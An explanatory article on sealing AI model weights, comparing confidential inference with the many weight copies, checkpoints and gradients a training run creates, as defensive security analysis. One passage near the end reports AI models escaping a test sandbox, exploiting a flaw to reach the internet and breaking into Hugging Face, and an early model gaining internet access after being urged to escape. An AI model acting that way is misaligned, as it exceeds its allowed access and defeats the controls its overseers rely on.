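# Sealing model weights during training versus during inference

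## What is a sealed model, and why does serving suit it?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, has hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, and for the biggest models the file holding them is a terabyte or more. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Sealing means setting up hardware and software so that a computer can use the weights but nobody, including its administrators, can read them or copy them out.

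The file is worth stealing because making it costs so much more than using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites public estimates that training cost 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief also gets the model without its owner's controls. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author points out that monitoring on the owner's service is useless once the thief runs the model independently, and that further training can remove the refusals the owner trained in.

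Nevo also gave a rough estimate of the danger from insiders. Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent. He called the calculation somewhat simplistic (it treats the 50 as independent), but he also said that hundreds of people had access even at the labs he thought most serious about security. Those people need to work with the weights, but few of them need a copy.

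### Training and inference

Inference means using a finished model, and serving means offering inference to users. The software turns a prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. Inference consists almost entirely of forward passes, and it doesn't change the weights.

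Training produces the weights, and it does so by repeating one step many thousands of times. The step has four parts. In the forward pass, the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic) run a batch of text through the model to get predictions of each next token, and a loss function scores how far those predictions fall from the real text. The backward pass works from that score back through the layers and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the change in the loss if the weight rose slightly. Different accelerators have worked on different slices of the batch, so they then exchange gradients and sum them, in an operation that engineers call an all-reduce. This is one case of collective communication, in which many chips combine their data. Last comes the update, which moves each weight a little way against its gradient:

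new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 2, a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.298. Common optimisers also keep running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, called the optimiser state, and use them to scale the step. A training run needs this state to continue, but a finished model can do without it.

A seal around training has to protect a different set of weights after every step, while a seal around serving protects one set for as long as the model is in use.

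### Keys that never leave their device

A hardware security module (HSM) lets people use a secret without holding it. It is a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses cryptographic keys. Utimaco, which makes HSMs, defines them similarly in *The Role of a GP HSM in Governing the AI Ecosystem*. Certificate authorities, whose signatures let a browser check that a website is genuine, keep their most sensitive keys in HSMs.

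A key in an HSM is non-exportable for three reasons. The device generates the key internally, so no earlier copy exists elsewhere. Outside software can use the key only through a few fixed commands, such as one that takes a document's fingerprint and returns a signature. No command returns the key itself in readable form. An intruder who takes over the server next to the HSM can request signatures and may do a lot of harm with them. Once the owner removes the intruder, the intruder can't get any more signatures, because the key never left the HSM.

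Weights are much larger than keys, which makes them harder to steal but also harder to seal inside hardware. A terabyte of weights is roughly 30 billion times the size of a 256-bit key. A thief can send a key out in a single message, whereas moving the weights takes time and traffic that a defender may notice or block. But one small chip can sign a document with a key in a fraction of a second, while a large model needs a group of powerful accelerators and so can't be put inside the HSMs now on sale.

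A common halfway measure is to seal the encryption key but not the weights themselves. The guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* tells organisations to encrypt weights in storage and keep the keys in an HSM, for decryption on demand. This protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but the server that requests decryption still holds readable weights in ordinary memory, where an administrator or an intruder can copy them. Nevo said attackers can wait until the weights are decrypted, and in 2024 he thought nearly all systems were vulnerable to this.

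Closing the gap means protecting data while a computer works on it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would do this most thoroughly, but its overheads are far too large for models of this size. The practical option is confidential computing, which runs the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read.

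### Sealed serving, step by step

The most complete public design is in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular. The design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

1. The owner encrypts the finished weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second one held in a key management system, a service that uses keys on request and does not hand them out. The scrambled weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
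2. Engineers build the program that will run inside the TEE. It is a generic loader, able to decrypt and run many different models, and it contains no secrets, because anyone with the program file could dig them out. The parties read its source code. If the build is reproducible, each of them can also compile it and check that the result matches the published file.
3. The host starts the program in a TEE. Processor features such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP keep its memory out of the operating system's reach, and the hardware turns off debugging tools. The accelerator has to join the protected area too, since the weights end up there. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a TEE of its own. The processor can re-encrypt the weights for it, or the GPU alone can hold the decryption key while the processor passes along data it cannot read.
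4. The hardware produces an attestation: a signed statement that contains fingerprints of the program, the operating system and the boot process. The statement also carries a fresh public key, made inside the TEE for this one exchange.
5. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the owner has approved. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the fresh public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so an eavesdropper on the host gains nothing.
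6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE. Readable weights then exist only in the protected memory of the processor and the accelerator.
7. Prompts go in and text comes out, through a single predefined channel to the host. Users can encrypt their prompts so that only the TEE can read them.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the same order for the company's own products. The hardware provides evidence, the evidence is validated, and then the key is released into protected memory. Where an accelerator lacks these features, designers can attach it to the processor's TEE as a kind of extension. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights then travel from processor to accelerator unencrypted.

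Under this scheme, the host's operator can request answers from the model but cannot read the weight file, much like a key in an HSM. The internals are less like an HSM because a general-purpose chip will run any program the owner has approved. The guarantee that only text comes out therefore depends on the loader's code and on reviewers having read that code properly.

A sealed model also depends on the key management system, and each way of running one has a drawback. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can then find the encrypted weights and their key, edit the access policy to add himself, and decrypt the weights without breaking the TEE. Running a key service on the owner's own machine prevents this, but the owner must then write it, defend it and check attestations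 correctly. The third option is to put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for its top two security levels as effectively requiring this. However, some TEEs have no lasting storage, so an owner who uses one has to keep it running and hold the key in its encrypted memory.

Old software is also a risk. Suppose researchers find a vulnerability in last year's loader, and the owner replaces the loader but forgets to remove the old version's fingerprint from the approved list. An attacker can then start the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, receive the key and exploit the vulnerability.

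Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply this procedure only to inference. Training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and interpretability research are outside their paper's scope. The procedure begins with finished weights, so if the owner trained the model outside a TEE, a readable copy existed before step 1, and a careless backup of it would make the other six steps pointless. The paper mentions that the owner can either harden the training servers as well as possible and destroy the readable copy right after encryption, or train the model inside a TEE, whose design the paper does not cover. Google DeepMind similarly writes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that an enclave could in principle cover a model's whole life from pre-training onward, but that private inference is easier to deploy.

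### What makes serving the easier case

Serving suits a sealed model partly because the weights are read-only. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, calls inference the easiest phase to protect in software because the saved model stays the same across millions of requests. The owner encrypts the model once, and every server decrypts the same file without having to write anything back. After a crash, the operator starts another server from that file. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme case, chips from a company named Taalas that have one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. They generate about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times what a GPU manages. Such a chip could never train the model it carries, since updating the weights would mean making a new chip.

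Serving code also changes rarely, so a serving team can manage the reviews that attestation requires. Attestation compares fingerprints, and changing a single line of a program changes its fingerprint, so each change needs another review and another entry on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one well-designed loader could run a wide range of models without frequent changes.

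A reply is also far smaller than the weights, at some thousands of bits compared with trillions, so a defender can tightly cap outgoing traffic without affecting users. RAND suggests that a server on which researchers run their own code might send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to send.

Across a whole public service, though, the output is no longer small. Nevo estimated that ChatGPT in 2024, with more than 100 million daily users and replies of thousands of bits, produced at least 100 billion bits a day. A thief might not need every bit of a 10-trillion-bit model. Models still work reasonably well with a quarter of the bits per weight, and many are mixtures of experts, built from parts of which perhaps one in eight would be useful alone. Together, these reduce the total to about 310 billion bits, which someone who quietly generated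 a tenth of ChatGPT's traffic would receive in about a month. This shows only that the amount of text no longer rules out the theft. Nobody knows how to turn ordinary replies back into a full set of weights, and the experts RAND interviewed ranged from calling it trivial to calling it mathematically impossible.

Finally, one copy of a model runs on a modest group of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights fills about 13 of them, and each group can serve users without waiting for any other. The chips within a group still have to pass data to one another, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their design. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among all 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a rack, which can hold a very large model. The encryption slows training more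 than it slows serving.

Serving has its own disadvantage because inference, as *CloakLM* notes, spreads across rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations. It also runs on different makes of chip. After Anthropic's cloud deals of November 2025, the newsletter writer Jang observed in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the company trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. A company gains little by sealing its weights on one kind of chip if it serves them unsealed on another.

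### RAND's scale and the call for a sealed device

The strength a seal needs depends on who wants the weights. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to match each. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers that the system should thwart | Some of what RAND asks for to protect weights |
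|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption in storage and transport |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, with keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access, even for authorised staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware caps on outgoing data |
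| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices made for machine learning |

Sealed serving belongs at SL4, and RAND attached conditions to it. The TEE must resist physical attack. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must run only code that was specified, audited and signed in advance, and that code may output only the model's answers. RAND judged in 2024 that GPU versions of confidential computing did not meet the condition on physical attack. The experts still agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step.

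For SL5, which RAND said nobody could then achieve, the report recommends something closer to a true HSM. The device would hold the weights themselves, not just the key to them, inside a tamperproof enclosure. RAND wants the enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules, although that standard has only four levels. The device would support inference and fine-tuning but have no function that outputs weights. Fine-tuning would also need limits, because someone free to choose the loss function could design one whose results reveal the weights a little at a time. The hardware would enforce these limits, so an attacker with a stolen signing key could not remove them by approving new code. The report cites the handling of certificate authorities' root keys as a precedent, and it rates this approach as far more robust than anything else it covers.

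RAND knew of no such device and listed questions a designer would have to answer, including whether weights should be able to move between devices so that a service can grow quickly, and how much freedom users should have over the neural network's architecture. Two of the questions concern training directly: whether the devices could keep weights synchronized across many GPUs, and how to stop someone from reconstructing weights from gradients. RAND expected every production deployment to use the devices, and the training environment to sit in a completely isolated computer network. If a company could not train inside the devices, it would load the finished weights into them within that network, and nothing else that stores data could leave it.

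In the two years since, the idea has gained a name and some organised support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, lists a "secure weight module" among the things still to be developed. The module would have no general-purpose software, only a minimal interface, fixed in hardware, for inference and perhaps other functions. The SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, has brought together more than 50 participants, including AI lab decision-makers, chip providers and data centre operators, to write a roadmap and a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. They argue that frontier AI development needs security standards that are specific to AI data centres, that developers can update, and that take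 researchers' productivity into account.

### Limits that apply to both phases

Sealing a model stops intruders from copying its weights, but those with access to the model can still use it for harm or train a smaller model on its answers (distillation). Confidential computing was never meant to address either problem, as Nevo stressed to Rodriguez and Harris.

Sealing also leaves the owner trusting many people and components. Someone may plant a fault in a chip at the factory. Side channels, such as timing or power use, can reveal what a protected program is doing. An attacker who gets into the machines where engineers build the loader can add code that leaks the weights, and the owner will then unknowingly approve the altered version's fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a 2016 security conference talk which showed that developers were downloading the tools for building one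 kind of enclave over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the right part of the network could have altered them. Encrypted weights also need guarding, because a thief can store them for years and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to be broken.

Physical attack is the largest gap in a TEE's protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definitions Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make reading a TEE's contents economically unattractive to the machine's operator, not impossible. Nevo said the threat model of the H100, the only GPU with confidential computing at the time, did not include physical attacks at all.

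In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks of this kind on server TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each places a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, at a cost ranging from about 50 dollars to under 1,000 dollars. The attacks exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone who watches or replays the traffic can work out what it contains. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products resist attacks on the memory connection.

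WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. This matters more than reading a single machine's memory, because someone who holds such a key can forge the statement in step 4, and the key management system in step 5 will then send the decryption key to a computer with no protection. TEE.fail showed that a similar deception works against NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

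The attacker needs time alone with a server. In a guarded data centre that the owner controls, this means getting past the guards or recruiting a member of staff, which is why RAND's higher security levels call for manned checkpoints and rules against anyone working alone. On a rented machine, or in a country whose government wants the weights, getting that time may be easy. The owner can also have the key management system reject any chip that is not on a list of the owner's machines. This stops an attacker from using a key taken from a server bought second-hand, but it doesn't help if the key came from a machine on the list.

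## What does a training run store, and how many copies does it make?

A sealed inference server protects one set of weights, which it loads from one file. A training run holds weights in the memory of thousands of chips, sends them over the network between those chips, and saves many copies to shared storage. Some of the run's other data is also enough to rebuild them.

### In the accelerators' memory

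According to *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025), the weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations take up most of an accelerator's memory during training. Activations are the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next.

A training run stores at least two copies of the weights. The forward and backward passes use a rounded working copy, because arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster. This copy is often in BF16, which takes two bytes per number. Near 0.3, BF16 values are about 0.002 apart, and a typical update is much smaller than that. Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which covers the trillion-weight model Ling-1T, gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0002, and a single update with the Adam optimiser is usually around the size of the learning rate. Adding 0.0002 to 0.3 in BF16 gives 0.3 again, however many times the trainer does it.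 So the trainer also keeps a master copy in four-byte numbers, applies each update there, and rounds the result to make the next working copy.

A training run can store a third copy of its weights. Inclusion AI used one-byte working weights, and its engineers noticed that the standard software also stored a transposed copy of each one-byte matrix to speed up the backward pass.

Adam and its common variant AdamW normally store their two running averages as four-byte numbers. Someone who steals only these averages can't run the model. The gradients add one more number per weight at each step, and they are more sensitive than they look.

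Activations matter less because anyone who can record enough of them to recover a weight matrix can normally read the matrix directly. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so ordinary linear algebra can recover the matrix from its exact inputs and outputs for enough different tokens.

### The arithmetic for a trillion weights

A model with one trillion weights, the size of Ling-1T, takes 1 TB to store for serving at one byte per weight. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a training run can restart, holds the four-byte master weights and Adam's two four-byte averages, so it takes 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB. It also holds small items such as random number seeds, which *MoFa* (2025) includes in its description of a full training state. A hundred retained checkpoints take 1,200 TB.

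Checkpoints from real runs are near this size or larger. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports checkpoints of about 1.3 TB, or 12.7 bytes per weight, from the 2025 training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.7 TB for a pretraining checkpoint of a 501-billion-weight model, or about 15 bytes per weight.

The 12-byte figure depends on the optimiser. Muon, a newer one, keeps a single buffer the same size as each weight matrix, as *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) explains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes large-scale pretraining as clearly shifting towards Muon. Storing Adam's averages in one byte each instead of four also saves space.

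| For one trillion weights | Adam | Muon | Adam with one-byte averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master weights | 4 TB | 4 TB | 4 TB |
| Optimiser state | 8 TB | 4 TB | 2 TB |
| One checkpoint | 12 TB | 8 TB | 6 TB |
| A hundred checkpoints | 1.2 PB | 0.8 PB | 0.6 PB |
| One-byte weights as a share of a checkpoint | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The Muon column is slightly too low in practice, because teams often use Muon only for the large matrices and AdamW for the rest. For example, the training recipe for a Portuguese language model in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) uses AdamW for the embeddings and normalisation layers.

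None of this helps the defender much, because a thief can discard the optimiser state and round the master weights to one byte each, which cuts the 12 TB to 1 TB. Rounding to four bits per weight cuts it to 0.5 TB. To run the model, he then needs only chips and the architecture, and RAND thinks he might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

A thief who took only the weights could even go on training the model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which reports work on the Aurora supercomputer, describes restarting a run from the weights alone, with a new optimiser state. An alarm triggered by a checkpoint-sized file leaving the building is therefore set for a file at least twelve times too big.

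### Fragments and whole copies

No single accelerator chip can hold a trillion-weight model along with everything needed to train it, so engineers divide the model, often in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips, and each chip does part of the multiplication. Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different chips. Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Under all of these methods, each chip holds a fragment of the model. Data parallelism instead duplicates the whole arrangement so that each duplicate can work on its own slice of the batch.

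Inclusion AI trained Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, on 2,016 GPUs, using eight-way expert parallelism and 21-way pipeline parallelism without splitting individual matrices. Each copy of the model used 8 × 21 = 168 GPUs, so the cluster held 12 complete copies, which were identical after every step. Each GPU held about 6 billion weights. The eight GPUs in an expert group were in the same server, so each server held 1/21 of the model, or about 48 billion weights.

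An intruder on one server would get only a piece of the weights, which is useless alone. He would need 21 servers, one for each pipeline stage, to get them all. Data parallelism makes this easier because it copies each stage to 12 servers, any of which would do. An intruder who can log in to one machine can probably log in to others, because training clusters run the same software everywhere and engineers administer the machines together. Sharding slows an intruder who has broken into one machine, but it does very little to stop an administrator.

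Some ways of dividing a model among GPUs still bring the fragments together during computation. In fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each GPU stores only a shard of the weights and optimiser state, but it gathers the rest of a layer's weights from the other GPUs just before computing that layer, then drops them afterwards. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a method tested on up to 12,288 GPUs, also rebuilds parameters when each module runs. With these methods, weights cross the links between chips at every step. Under plain FSDP, a malicious program on one GPU could save each layer as it arrived and have the whole model by the end of a single forward pass.

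### How often runs save, and what they keep

When one accelerator or server fails, the whole run usually stops, and whatever was in memory is gone. Checkpoints limit the loss, but each save takes time. The usual guide to the best interval is the Young–Daly formula:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

For the main phase of the Solar Open run, Lablup estimated 18 seconds per save and 56 hours between failures, which gives an optimal interval of 45 minutes between saves. The team saved about every 2 hours 13 minutes, so it lost more work per failure than necessary. Later, while training on longer texts, it shortened the interval to 81 minutes. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about the training of the Apertus models, uses the same formula and gets a checkpoint every 250 iterations.

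Because of the square root, cutting the save time to a ninth makes the best interval a third as long. So faster storage leads to more copies. Inclusion AI cut Ling-1T's save time from 269 seconds to 30, and saved every 48 minutes. That is 30 checkpoints a day. At 12 TB each they would come to 360 TB a day, and a team that deleted nothing would have its hundred checkpoints in a little over three days. (Encryption, if it lengthened each save, would push the other way.)

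Reflection AI saved a checkpoint every 250 steps in pretraining and every two steps in reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning checkpoint took 14.5 TB, about 29 bytes per weight, so it must contain much more than master weights and two averages. Meta was already checkpointing every 30 minutes in earlier work, according to *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Most of these files are soon deleted. The common rule, which *RetainZ* (2026) sets out, is to keep the latest few checkpoints, delete the oldest once a new one is safely stored, and exempt some "milestones" from deletion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, suggests keeping two. The Aurora project kept two full checkpoints, so that a crash during a save could never leave it without a good one. It also kept a weights-only checkpoint, which holds the part a thief wants, from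 every thousandth step.

Other teams keep far more checkpoints. Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days, during which the cluster's storage use grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly from checkpoints. That increase is the size of nearly 400 checkpoints.

Developers and researchers have good reasons to keep old checkpoints. Inclusion AI averages several late checkpoints to produce its final models, instead of gradually lowering the learning rate as usual, and reports gains of one to two points on benchmarks. Researchers also use old checkpoints to study how a model learns. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 42 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly released model, beginning at step 0. A rule requiring the destruction of every intermediate checkpoint would improve security, but these teams would have to change how they work.

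Each save also leaves copies along its route. In the Solar Open cluster, the data went from GPU memory to a staging buffer in the server's ordinary memory, through the operating system's file cache, and then over the network to shared storage. The software allocated the staging buffer at the start and reused it for every save, so between saves it presumably still held the server's last shard. After some restarts, servers read files from a cache left by a previous session, so file contents, probably including pieces of checkpoints, had stayed in ordinary memory after the job that loaded them ended.

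Training runs make intermediate copies of the weights for speed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that copying the weights to the processor's memory and writing them out in the background cut the pause for each save from about 60 seconds to 6 to 8 seconds. *What Broke & Why* recommends writing to a fast disk inside the server first and then mirroring to network storage, which creates a second copy of each file.

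Deleted checkpoints can also stay on the drive. On the solid-state drives that *RetainZ* covers, the system recovers space by resetting a whole zone at a time, so a deleted checkpoint can remain until everything else in its zone has also expired. Encryption makes all these leftover copies useless to a thief without the key, but only if each shard is encrypted before it leaves protected memory for the staging buffer in ordinary memory.

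Shared storage also puts all the shards in one place. Each Solar Open server wrote at most about 26 GB of each checkpoint, or about 2 per cent, but all the servers wrote to the same file system, so anyone with permission to read the checkpoint directory could copy every shard.

### Rebuilding the weights from gradients

Designers might be tempted to seal the weights and leave the gradients alone, since a gradient says how the model should change and not what it is. But training is deterministic once the gradients are known. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the update rule adds up to:

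current weights = old weights − learning rate × sum of all gradients since

With Adam the sum is more complicated, because each step also depends on two running averages. But the old checkpoint contains both averages, so anyone who has it can replay the optimiser step by step.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a system on this principle to save a checkpoint at every step without slowing the GPUs. The all-reduce already sends gradients over the network, so the system marks the final, summed gradients as they leave the training servers, and network switches copy them to a few "shadow" servers that have CPUs but no GPUs. Each shadow server holds an earlier copy of its part of the model and applies the same optimiser step as the GPUs, so it ends up with the same weights. On a test cluster of 12 training servers and four shadow servers, training ran about as fast as it did without checkpointing.

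A spy could rebuild checkpoints the same way with a tapped switch and some cheap servers. He would need one full checkpoint of any age, or possibly just the code, the random seed that produced the starting weights, and every gradient from the first step on. Either way, he would also need the optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate at each step, and he couldn't miss any updates. Bhardwaj and colleagues took great care over lost packets because a gap makes the rebuilt checkpoint invalid. An engineer needs that precision to resume a run exactly where it stopped, but a spy might accept a copy that had drifted a little.

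The main reason not to worry about leaked gradients is their volume. A trillion gradients at two bytes each come to 2 TB for every step, so copying 1 TB of weights out of the building once is far easier. The risk comes from equipment inside the building. If the designers leave a switch, a monitoring server or a storage system outside the seal because it handles "only gradients", whoever controls that machine can keep a current copy of the model there. RAND asked designers of a sealed device how to stop people reconstructing weights from gradients, and that question applies to these machines as much as to the chips.

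Gradients also end up in storage. LowDiff, the system in *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025), saves the compressed gradients that training already produces as small "differential" checkpoints between full ones. *TierCheck* (2026) describes how to recover from a failure by applying such files in batches to an older checkpoint. An old checkpoint and the gradient files saved after it together make a complete copy of the current model, so the gradient files should have access rules as strict as those for the weights.

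### Copies for reinforcement learning and evaluation

After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so large runs tend to do it on a separate set of accelerators. Those accelerators should use the latest weights, so the trainer has to keep sending them new copies.

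*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the trainer's GPUs send new weights directly to the GPUs of every inference replica, without passing them through ordinary memory or storage. This is better for a seal than sending the weights through the file system, but every replica still holds the full model. At Reflection AI, the inference machines fetch new weights from the trainer's memory and relay them to one another, and each machine pauses to verify them before switching over. Its reinforcement learning campaign ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports a transfer system that supports synchronising a trillion-weight model in under a second.

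*WeightBridge* (2026) explains that trainer and inference workers split the model up differently, so transferring the weights means rearranging the pieces as well as copying them. A program at one end or the other must therefore have access to unsealed weights. The paper also describes an asynchronous mode, in which workers keep generating with the old weights while the new ones arrive, so more than one version of the model is in use at a time.

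Some machines in the system don't need the weights of the model being trained. Reflection AI uses disposable sandboxes, spread across several data centres and cloud providers, to run the code its model writes, and these need to receive only the model's commands. Its judge, a fixed model that reviews the attempts, doesn't take part in the weight updates. A designer could leave the sandboxes and the judge outside the seal without exposing the trained model's weights.

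Evaluation makes more copies. Inclusion AI tests checkpoints during the run, spreading each one over several servers because a trillion-weight model won't fit on one. The Laguna report describes using the same software to serve automated evaluations, internal users, customers and reinforcement learning. These uses are all inference, which is encouraging for sealing because a version of the sealed loader could handle them if it could accept new weights every few minutes.

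Frequent updates have made one more kind of data sensitive, the partial updates that contain only the changed weights. Sending a trillion weights in BF16 means sending 2 TB each time, so engineers have looked for ways to send less. The rounding that makes a master copy necessary also leaves most weights with the same BF16 value after a small update, so the inference workers don't need those weights again. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses this to send only the values that changed, with no loss of accuracy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates 32 to 54 times smaller than the full weights, and up to about 100 times smaller after compression, with bit-for-bit identical results.

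For the trillion-weight model, a hundredfold reduction would shrink each update to about 20 GB. A thief who already had one copy could then follow the run by taking a hundredth of the data needed to steal the whole model again at each step. This wouldn't help under the tightest limits on outgoing data, since a single update would take more than five years to get out at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour. Under looser limits, an early theft would be worth much more than the stolen copy alone, because the thief could keep that copy up to date.

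## Are weights more exposed before release than after?

Neither period is worse in every way. Insiders are the bigger danger before release. A training run makes many copies of the weights, more staff can usually read them, and the systems that hold them change daily. Release puts the weights into more buildings, some of which belong to other companies, and onto servers that accept requests from the public, so the owner has more sites and connections to defend.

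### Copies, people, connections and time

Exposure depends on how many readable copies of the weights exist, how many people can reach one, how the machines that hold them connect to the outside, and how long these conditions last. RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model (such as fine-tuning), internal deployment to the company's own staff, a public API, and on-premises deployment. A public API lets customers' software send prompts to the model and receive answers. In on-premises deployment, another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

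| | Training and research | Internal use | Public API | On-premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Many versions, in memory and in storage | Identical copies of a few versions | Identical copies in many data centres | At least one per customer |
| People | Often hundreds who can read the weights | Many users, few who need to read the weights | Millions of users, few who need to read the weights | The customer's administrators |
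| Connections | Code, data and software packages come in; logs and results go out | Staff computers and internal tools | The public internet, through a text channel | Whatever the customer allows |
| Time | Weeks or months, but checkpoints may last for years | From the end of training onwards | Months or years | As long as the customer keeps the file |

Release adds new copies of the weights, while the old checkpoints and research copies still exist. So if a company sealed nothing, its model would be most exposed after release. If it seals its public service, it removes most of the readable copies there, and those that remain are mainly in training and research.

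Weights are easier to isolate during training than during inference, at least in principle. Nobody outside the company needs to reach a training cluster, so the owner could cut it off from the internet. RAND's SL5 calls for complete network isolation of the weights "except for production use", because a public service has to stay online. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), speaking as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

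A training cluster has many outside connections until its owner cuts it off. Engineers constantly bring in new code and data, and the code relies on packages that strangers maintain. In December 2022, attackers compromised a package that PyTorch, the most widely used training software, depended on. RAND cites this case and a 2024 campaign that the security company Oligo called the first known attack on AI workloads in the wild.

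Test environments can have gaps that their owners don't know about. In July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). The models found a flaw in another company's software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would help them in the test. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already gained broad internet access from a sandbox, after a researcher urged it to try to escape. Neither incident was a theft of weights, but a human intruder who found the same kind of flaw could try to send data out through it.

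A training run lasts weeks or months, while a public service may last for years, which gives an attacker longer to find a way in. But the weights lose value as he waits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, gives an estimate that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, someone who steals a model 16 months after its release saves a quarter of the computation he would have saved on the first day.

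### How many people should be able to read the weights?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless far fewer people are authorised to access them, for example a number in the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about how much good and how much harm would come from other measures that greatly hinder productivity and collaboration.

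Nevo's estimate of a 36 per cent chance that 50 trusted employees all keep the secret shows why the number of people matters. If a company wants a 90 per cent chance that nobody leaks, then with 20 people it can tolerate odds of about 1 in 190 that any given person is a leaker. With 300 people, the odds have to be below about 1 in 2,800. No background check can establish a person's odds of leaking that precisely. The calculation also counts only deliberate leaks, not thefts that use an employee's stolen password.

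Part of the disagreement is over what access means, and RAND's benchmark for SL3 separates it into several kinds. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, on machines that limit how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work on the weights directly, inside an isolated network that no storage device can leave. Only 20 may make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND argues that restricted interfaces like these remove much of the conflict between security and productivity, because researchers can do most experiments without being able to take the weights.

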